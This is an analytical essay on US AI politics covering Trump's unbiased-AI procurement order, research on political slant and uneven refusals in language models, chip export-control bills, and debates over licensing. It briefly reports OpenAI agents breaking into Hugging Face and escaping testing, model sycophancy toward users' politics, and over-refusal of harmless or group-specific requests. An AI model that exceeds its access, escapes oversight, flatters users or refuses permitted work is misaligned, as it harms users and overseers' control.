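- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
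- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The exception at the end is important because a vendor can meet the order's demand for openness about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), specifications or test results. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

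Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to explain how agencies should apply this. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December, three weeks late, as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must now include contract terms on the two principles in every new request for bids. They should also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles. The guidance excludes national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where they can. It expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

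| What agencies must request from a vendor | What they may also request |
|---|---|
| The policy on acceptable use | System prompts and relevant details of training |
| A model, system or data card, which summarizes training, risks and test scores | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests |
| Tutorials or guides for users | The types of output that safety filters restrict |
| A way for users to report bad outputs | Changes made to comply with foreign regulations |

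Most large vendors already publish much of what is in the left-hand column. Vought told agencies that, where practicable, they should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also dropped the words "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle, so it sounds more even-handed but no longer gives an example of "ideological dogmas." Neither document sets a minimum score for models or limits how often they may refuse. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny.

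### The case that refusals are slanted

The nuclear apocalypse example comes from what Musk has called the Caitlyn Jenner test, named after the transgender former athlete. The user asks whether the model would misgender Jenner if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and demands a one-word yes or no. According to Dossier, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude respond with lectures, though the piece provides no transcripts.

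Asking whether a model would misgender someone to save billions of lives is a loaded question, but it is a fair test of priorities. Most people who think misgendering is wrong would still do it in that case. A model that answers no has learned to treat a rule of courtesy as absolute. AI safety researchers should find that worrying by their own standards, since they want systems that can tell a small harm from a catastrophe. Still, a one-word answer to a far-fetched hypothetical doesn't reveal much about how a model handles ordinary requests, so critics need evidence of a pattern.

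Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who work mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for warning about catastrophic risks. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 refused to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique, but when given the same request about Christianity, it produced a long list of the religion's harms.

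Another AI model then scored the answers for how evenly they treated each pair in tone and framing, and for how much real help they gave. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for even treatment and 76% for help. The best commercial model was Grok 4.1 Fast, with 47% and 88%, but the newer Grok 4.3 scored only 25% and 72%, so a developer's opposition to "woke" AI does not guarantee balance. These scores depend on how the AI judge assesses bias, although the researchers found that other leading models ranked the systems in the same order.

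Models also protect some groups more than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often models refused harmful requests aimed at different groups. Every model refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims, while Christians and atheists were consistently among the three religious groups with the fewest refusals. Developers may well have paid more attention to groups that face more abuse. But a Christian who asked a model for the same insult about several religions would see an uneven rule and not the developer's reasons for it.

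Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, looked at who is asking instead of who is the target. They gave models short biographies of imaginary users, 2,700 in all, followed by questions from election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Most of the models rarely refused. Among those that did so more often, three showed these differences by the user's stated ideology:

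| Share of questions refused | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, by between 9 and 13 percentage points. The questions were identical, so the disparity is real, but the refusal rates for neutral users make it harder to explain. Llama 3.1 refused neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so it seems to have favoured liberals more than it penalized conservatives. Claude Haiku refused both liberals and conservatives more often than neutral users.

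A few researchers think a political slant is unavoidable. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligning a model with human values will make it lean left. If that is correct, the slant critics object to comes from alignment itself, not just from careless decisions by raters.

### How far the lean depends on the test

Researchers usually measure a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire designed for people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three such questionnaires, one containing 1,540 items from Pew surveys. All six models leaned left on all three. They then repeated the 500 most partisan Pew items with an added sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

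Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the items. With it, the figure dropped to 14–43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to 85–93%. Models tend to agree with their users. They learn this tendency, called sycophancy, because human raters prefer agreeable answers. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that part of the default lean is sycophancy towards an imagined researcher. When asked what answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

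This weakens the claim that a model has fixed political views, but it doesn't resolve the complaint. Most people don't state their party before asking a question, so they may get the default answers, which lean left on this kind of test.

A model can lean one way when it answers a questionnaire and the other way when it summarizes the news. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news events, then compared the summaries with coverage from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. GPT leaned slightly left and Gemini leaned right, although a Gemini model had tied for the furthest left on one of the questionnaires in Törnberg and Schimmel's study.

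Refusal rates also vary with how users raise a topic. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations when users asked directly for its opinion on contested topics. When users argued a case instead, no model refused in more than about 1% of conversations.

Even the direction of the disparity can change. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants, in which scripted users revealed randomly assigned views through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5, from the same company. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives somewhat more often, and Grok 4.3 refused both sides about equally.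 The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and different definitions of refusal, but someone could make Anthropic look biased in either direction by citing only one of them.

Developers' own tests need similar caution. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrasing each topic from five political angles. OpenAI wrote the standard for bias and used one of its own models to grade the answers. It counted unjustified political refusals as a form of bias and reported that they were rare. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most, which suggests that the models echoed liberal users more than conservative ones.

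### Technical fault or political choice?

Many bad refusals have nothing to do with politics. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied false refusals, where a model declines a harmless task. One version of Llama 2 refused 74% of the time when it was asked to judge whether text was offensive and wasn't required to answer in a set format. On a logic task, changes in wording made almost no difference to refusals. The word "offensive" probably resembles material the model had learned to avoid, so it treated requests to detect insults as requests to write them.

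Some disparities in refusals don't favour any particular side. *PowerBench* (2026) tested requests that would shift power from some people to others, written in different languages, and found that each model refused markedly more often in some languages than in others. But those languages differed from model to model, so the biases cancelled out on average. A deliberate political programme would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Each model also tended to refuse ordinary control requests more often in the same languages, which suggests a general habit rather than a judgment about the content.

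Developers can also miss disparities in refusals when their bias tests grade only the content of answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines such tests. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 that involved North Koreans and 33 of 60 that involved Americans. A test that discards refusals before grading would miss that difference.

None of this fully excuses the developers. When Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza, all six systems took a position and adapted it to the user. They can give opinions, so their reticence on abortion reflects something in how developers handle politics. Phan and colleagues found that some of the unevenness is fixable. With about 1,000 training prompts, they raised a small open model's score for even treatment from 21% to 62% and for helpfulness from 52% to 95%. A developer may not have intended an uneven refusal, but it is choosing to keep it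 if it knows about the problem and can reduce it with little training.

### A neutrality rule is also a rule about speech

Critics of the order reply that Trump responded to one kind of control by imposing another. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the order with Biden's, which warned that irresponsible use of AI had worsened discrimination and called for accountability. Trump treated that concern as ideology to be removed. His order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts a model should not incorporate, although social scientists study both. A model that explains the evidence for systemic racism could be following the truth-seeking principle, yet a hostile official could decide that it breaks the neutrality principle.

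A developer that uses one model for all its customers has a reason to change it for all of them to satisfy the order, and an official who can cancel a contract over "ideological dogmas" has considerable influence over what counts as one. Defenders of the order can fairly answer that the government is a customer, that any buyer may ask for a product that doesn't lecture its staff, and that vendors remain free to sell other products to everyone else. But Jordan's inquiry rested on the idea that government pressure on AI companies over bias could amount to censorship, and by that standard, pressure from a Republican administration deserves the same suspicion.

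Neutrality alone can't settle the matter either. Timoneda points out that neutrality is still a position on how to handle political speech, and the options have different drawbacks. Gemma treats all users alike on abortion by giving none of them an opinion. GPT-5.5 nearly always offers one, but shifts it towards the user's view. An official could call either model neutral or biased without misreading the order.

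The critics are right that developers make political choices when they train a model, that some refusals disproportionately affect conservatives and Christians, and that companies disclose too little for users to check. Their opponents are right that the evidence doesn't show a single, consistent bias against conservatives, and that a president's definition of neutrality is no less political than a company's. None of this affects whether a model should help someone make a nerve agent. Yet under Vought's guidance, an agency checking for ideological bias may ask a vendor which outputs its safety filters restrict, and a vendor that answered honestly would list chemical weapons alongside any political topics it blocks.

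## Why do chip export rules split both parties?

Chip export rules have won support in both parties because the politicians who defend them mostly talk about China's military and seldom mention AI safety. Unlike refusals, the rules don't affect what a chatbot will discuss. They are still politically contested. A Republican president loosened them, Republican committee chairmen tried to tighten them again, and Democrats accused the president of giving in to China.

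### What the rules control

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that the statute covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales need a licence, based on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who will use it.

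BIS scores a chip's power by multiplying how many trillion operations it can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Since late 2023 the main threshold has been 4,800. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, sells one called the H200 that performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Its H20, designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion and scores about 2,400.

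Who is buying matters because the Commerce Department keeps a blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers were criticizing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to the list.

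The rules also have a large gap. BIS does not treat renting out computing power as an export, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese developer that cannot buy a restricted chip may still be able to use one in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre over the internet.

### The safety argument

Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips. Few companies can make them, and chips can't be copied like software, so denying them to a rival slows it down. If rivals are further behind, American developers risk less by delaying a release to test it properly. Officials can also see from licence applications who is gathering enough chips abroad to train a powerful model.

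Each part of this argument has a weakness. Smuggling and renting chips reduce the delay, and a country that can't buy chips has more reason to make its own. An American company that trains a model in Texas needs no export licence, so officials can't use the rules to monitor the largest training runs at home, and Biden needed a separate reporting requirement for those.

The extra time helps safety only if somebody uses it for safety. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants the lead because AI helps to improve AI. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he argued that this means "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead." His argument supports denying China chips, but it also supports America building as fast as it can. A China hawk can therefore back the same bill as a safety advocate but want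 to use the lead to speed up development rather than to make AI safer.

### From Biden's controls to Trump's reversals

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then released modified chips that fell within the limits. The Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with them.

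In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden's officials extended the chip export controls to most of the world. Their "AI diffusion" rule put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and other adversaries remained shut out. This version of the controls best fitted the safety argument because it would have shown officials where large groups of chips were going almost everywhere. It was also the easiest to attack as overreach because it capped sales to friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

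But Trump's officials were not consistently looser than Biden's. In April 2025 they halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, which Biden had not done. In July they said they would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%.

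Paying the Treasury a share of H200 sales is a strange condition for a security rule, because it doesn't change how much the chips would help the Chinese military. The better defence of the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but few Chinese buyers seem to have wanted the chips. Commerce granted licences in May 2026, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter. By early December, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under the licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The administration still banned sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but that ban was only a policy, which a president can change.

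### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress responded with four main bills. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include three of them in the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Votes and sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China and other adversaries for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | 42–2 in a House committee, with one member voting present | Cleared for the defence bill |
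| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | 42–0 in the same committee | Cleared for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment within 150 days | Two senators from each party introduced it | Cleared for the defence bill, with softer rules on servicing equipment |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS regulate the use of restricted chips over the internet | 51–0 in committee, then 369–22 in the House | Passed by the House only; the AI Overwatch Act now has language on the same problem |

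In 2025 a provision in the defence bill would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. It had backers in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it and negotiators removed it. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the provision, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against him. In July 2026 he got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the next defence bill, but the bill then stalled until after the midterms.

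A scandal at Nvidia helped revive the effort in November. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and suspect Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips. Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules.

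Shortly before that hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, approved adding the three bills to the defence package. Faisal described him as the last lawmaker who needed to consent. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he had never signalled support for them before.

None of the three measures had become law by 8 December. Al Bayan's *فضيحة إنفيديا تشعل الكونغرس.. 3 قوانين أمريكية لتشديد الخناق على الصين* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, noted that Trump might still object, although Vice President Vance had just called for more effort to keep the best American technology out of the wrong hands. A veto would be politically difficult for Trump because the same bill funds the military. The European Union's trade commissioner had "serious concerns" about the MATCH Act and said that allies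 should agree on controls rather than have them imposed. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants chip limits, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

### How each camp describes the rules

Mast treats advanced chips as weapons and wants Congress to review their export much as it has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he said that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent" and that his bill would keep the chips from "Chinese commie spies".

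Democratic hawks reach the same conclusion but blame different people. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, told the December hearing that Huang had put the country at risk for profit and that his friends in the Trump administration had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In her account, export rules restrain a powerful corporation as well as Beijing.

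Nvidia and its allies in government want the world to build its AI on American chips. They argue that China will get chips from somewhere, and that America gains more influence by selling it slightly older ones than by refusing. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders in September to keep location checks out of the defence bill. It warned that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" would make foreign customers distrust American products. Anthropic did not join the industry's opposition.

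This camp has a fair point about trust, because a foreign bank may hesitate to buy a chip that American law requires to report its location. But it is harder to argue that tracking would ruin Nvidia's business now that the company has announced, on 30 November, that it would require some foreign customers to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

Some of Trump's supporters described the same rules as a plot by his enemies. In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, shared a post claiming that the AI Overwatch Act "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and commented "Correct." Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the post blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff for the bill. Laura Loomer, a prominent pro-Trump activist, also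 attacked the bill. Sacks later reportedly made a similar complaint about Trump's draft order on testing, saying that AI rules are what "doomers" want.

The accusation has a small basis in fact. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for broader AI safeguards, supported the bill and gave Republicans on the committee a fact sheet defending it. But the fact sheet based its case on China's need for better chips and Trump's own AI Action Plan, and the bill was written by a Republican chairman and had fifteen Republican co-sponsors. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, replied that foreign governments and corporate lobbyists were behind the influencers who called the bill "anti Trump". Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) quotes this charge but gives no evidence for it.

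Darrell Issa, a California Republican, objected on more traditional grounds, saying that the bill would begin to turn Congress into a regulator and that "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted Congress's review moved to the start of the licensing process so that it wouldn't hold up production.

### Where the votes divide

Recorded votes on export rules don't show the usual partisan split, in which most Democrats would support the rules and most Republicans would oppose them. On the AI Overwatch Act, two Republicans voted no and Issa voted present, while every Democrat who voted supported it. All 22 votes against the Remote Access Security Act also came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Those 22 were only about a tenth of the party's House members.

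Chip export bills also draw sponsors from both parties. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign policy think tank, lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the first backers of the Senate's AI Overwatch Act. It lists four House members from each party as backers of the Chip Security Act. Legis1 later counted 17 Republican and 13 Democratic supporters of that bill.

These figures probably overstate the agreement. Sponsors often recruit colleagues in pairs, one from each party, to make a bill look bipartisan. Members of a foreign affairs committee are also likely to worry about China more than the average member does. The House passed the remote access bill through a procedure meant for uncontroversial measures. In January its majority leader, Steve Scalise, had not taken a position on the AI Overwatch Act, though he had a large say in whether the full House would vote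 on it. Members won't have to vote on the act separately when it is part of a defence bill.

One vote did split along party lines. During the committee's debate on the AI Overwatch Act, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security. The statement would not have restricted any sales, but adopting it would have meant saying that Trump was wrong. The committee rejected it, and Mast said it disregarded the security conditions on the sales. Yet a week earlier, Mast had publicly told Sacks that he advised against selling the H200. He and his colleagues were willing to limit the president's power over chip sales but not to formally condemn how he had used it.

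The main division is between Congress and the White House, and it divides Republicans. There is less evidence of a split among Democrats. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, wanted to ban H200 sales outright but settled for a weaker bill after Mast added a two-year ban on Blackwell chips (18 months in the Senate's version). That disagreement was over how strict to be. The Biden administration had also allowed some sales, as Trump's spokesman pointed out in September, but Democrats in Congress have not defended a looser policy in these votes.

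### What the national-security label protected

The label gave Republicans a way to restrict Trump without appearing to oppose him. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, says the law "codifies President Trump's restrictions", although it would limit the president's power. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, supporters of location checks likewise presented them as part of his AI Action Plan. Sacks and Loomer attacked the AI Overwatch Act, which gave Republicans a clear party cue to oppose it, but only three Republicans on the committee declined to vote for it. Most of this support came before the Nvidia scandal, so the scandal can't explain it, although it may well have swayed Scott. The public also leans towards limits, with 57% in a survey reported in Prokerala's *Republican Senator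 says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) favouring strict limits on sales of the most advanced chips to China.

The label did not save the diffusion rule, which dealt mostly with countries that few Americans regard as enemies. It also did not stop Trump from trading access to the H200 for a share of the revenue, and the bills headed for the defence package would still let him license that chip unless Congress objected. The parties still used the issue against each other. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race." The White House answered that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" under Biden. Each party claimed to be the stricter one, which is unusual in a partisan fight and probably helps keep the rules in place.

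But the agreement is about China, so supporters of other safeguards can't count on it. At the December hearing, Scott said that losing the AI race was "not an option." Warren said she would fight in the next Congress to rein in the unlimited development of AI, but that people should oppose arming the Chinese military whatever they thought of AI regulation in general. Because she separated the two issues, a Republican like Scott can easily vote with her on chips but has no reason to join her on anything else.

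## Why is licensing attacked as a threat to liberty?

Export rules mostly restrict sales to foreigners. A domestic licence would restrict American companies that want to train or release a model at home, so its supporters can't appeal to fear of China in the same way. Companies can also usually publish software without permission, and the government has to act afterwards if it does harm. Licensing would reverse this by making companies wait for official approval. Opponents see that wait as the threat to liberty, but they have also made the same charge against bills that would not have imposed it.

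### How a licence would work

A developer planning to train a new model first checks whether the plan meets the law's trigger, the condition that makes a licence necessary. Lawmakers have often based triggers on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Nvidia's H200 chips average 40% of their top speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours of chip time, or roughly 32,000 chips running for three months. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, that costs about $175 million.

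A developer above the line would apply to an agency, describing the model, the security around it and the planned tests. The agency or an outside laboratory would then test the model for particular dangers, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen. If the results were good enough, the agency would grant a licence, perhaps with conditions. Otherwise it could refuse, and it could revoke a licence after an accident or a worrying new test. Drug companies go through a similar process before they sell a new medicine.

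The law would also have to say when a developer needs permission. Before training, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so officials would mainly judge the developer and its precautions. Before release, they could test the finished model, but it may already have caused harm by then. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, so requiring a licence only for public release might not have prevented the break-in.

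Licensing differs from milder rules because it lets officials refuse permission. A developer that only has to register, run tests or report the results can still release its model even if the results alarm officials.

### Most Claude models fell below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that undermine the 10^26-operation trigger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Some of the models trained below that level set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed limits that laboratories would set for themselves, and neither man was writing about a licensing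 bill.

Under a licensing rule with this trigger, Anthropic could therefore have released most of its 2026 models without applying for a licence. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for plans that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If dangerous models need less compute than people assumed, someone could train one outside the monitored clusters. A commenter replied that Kaplan had said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

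Kaplan credits better training methods. If such methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would need 7.5 × 10^25 in two years. Its developer would no longer have to apply for a license, though the model would be just as dangerous.

Legislators could lower the threshold to 10^25, the figure the European Union uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. By the same arithmetic, a training run of that size costs about $17.5 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also support the complaint that licensing burdens small companies.

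Another option is to measure something other than compute. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objected that the later stages matter too much to leave out. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan would combine tests of what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI does.

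Those tests would measure danger better than compute does, but if a law used them to decide who needs a licence, a developer would have to build the model to find out whether it needed a licence to build it. A law could avoid this problem by using compute or spending to decide who must run tests, and the test results to decide who needs permission.

### From Altman's testimony to the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

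The best-known endorsement of licensing came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale". Under his proposal, the agency could take a licence away, and outside experts would audit developers. Altman also said that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

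Licensing began with backers in both parties. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a framework that September. They wanted an independent body to license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, as well as models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents.

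Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, supplied much of the language for the other side. In a June 2023 essay he borrowed an economist's phrase about Prohibition, "Baptists and bootleggers". The Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and the bootleggers profited from the ban. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from competitors.

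His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October. It named statism, central planning and regulatory capture among the enemies of progress, and said that deaths are "a form of murder" when AI that could have prevented them was held back. It also listed existential risk alongside "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as harmful ideas.

Open-source developers, who publish a model's weights so that anyone can run or modify it, had a more practical objection. If a licence made the original developer responsible for how people later used the model, nobody could safely publish weights, because developers can't recall published weights or supervise every copy. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in July 2023 that licensing would leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies and governments, and that this concentration was itself dangerous.

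### Was SB 1047 a licensing law?

In 2024, these arguments were applied to an actual bill, California's Senate Bill 1047, whose requirements some opponents called licensing. The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Companies would have had to test such models to make sure they didn't harm people (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*). They would also have had to protect the models from theft, keep the ability to shut them down, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

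The bill was not a licensing scheme, because developers would not have needed any agency's permission to train or release a model. Developers themselves would have had to judge whether a release carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, or similar harm. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law. An earlier version was somewhat closer to licensing, because developers would have submitted safety certifications to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, though they would not have needed the office's approval. Legislators removed both the office and the perjury penalty in August.

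Opponents had better arguments than the "licensing" label. A company that couldn't predict what a court would consider an unreasonable rist might cancel a release, with much the same effect as if an official had refused to allow it. Developers of open models would also have remained partly responsible for changes that other people made cheaply to the published weights.

The dispute did not split neatly along party lines. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of California's members of Congress, all Democrats, took the unusual step of intervening against the state bill. Elon Musk supported the bill.

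Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did not object that it required a licence. Kaplan's figures support Newsom's point about size. But this is a reason to choose a better trigger, and someone who thinks small models are dangerous may want to regulate more developers. According to the state, SB 53, the narrower law Newsom signed a year later, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

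### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Licensing can help established companies because its fixed costs weigh more heavily on small ones. Suppose an application costs $10 million in legal work, testing and delay. A company that spends $1 billion on a model pays an extra 1%, while a start-up that spends $20 million pays an extra 50%. The large company may welcome the rule if it drives the start-up away. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California's legislators did with the $100 million threshold. But a start-up that builds its product on a free model from Meta would still lose out if the risk of lawsuits led Meta to stop publishing models.

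David Sacks has pressed this argument hardest. In October 2025, as the White House adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026, after leaving that post, he told the laboratories to slow themselves down. Basu reported that Trump's allies in venture capital shared his suspicion. Venture capitalists have money in the laboratories' competitors, so they have an interest too. Still, their theory can be checked, because it implies that the largest companies should support strict rules.

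AI companies mostly haven't pushed for strict rules, contrary to Sacks's theory that they want such rules in order to shut out rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. In May 2025 Altman told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous", two years after he had proposed a licensing agency. OpenAI also opposed SB 53, and asked California to strengthen it only after its own models had escaped from testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened that bill before it passed. This is regulatory capture of a sort, since companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves, but they were weakening the rules for everyone, including their rivals.

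Anthropic fits the theory better. It cautiously supported SB 1047 after the amendments, and its chief executive now wants rules to slow frontier AI development. Yet some of the people calling for the toughest rules stand to lose by them. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. They spoke for themselves, not their employers, but a pause would hardly protect their companies' profits.

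The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan comes closest to testing Sacks's advice. Pachocki proposed that each laboratory commit not to pass certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan was eager to work on shared measures but doubted that loss was the right one. If laboratories made such commitments and kept them even to their own disadvantage, their warnings would be harder to call a ploy. But Sacks's advice is harder for a whole industry to follow than for a single company, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may run into antitrust law unless the government allows it.

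### Effective altruism's reputation

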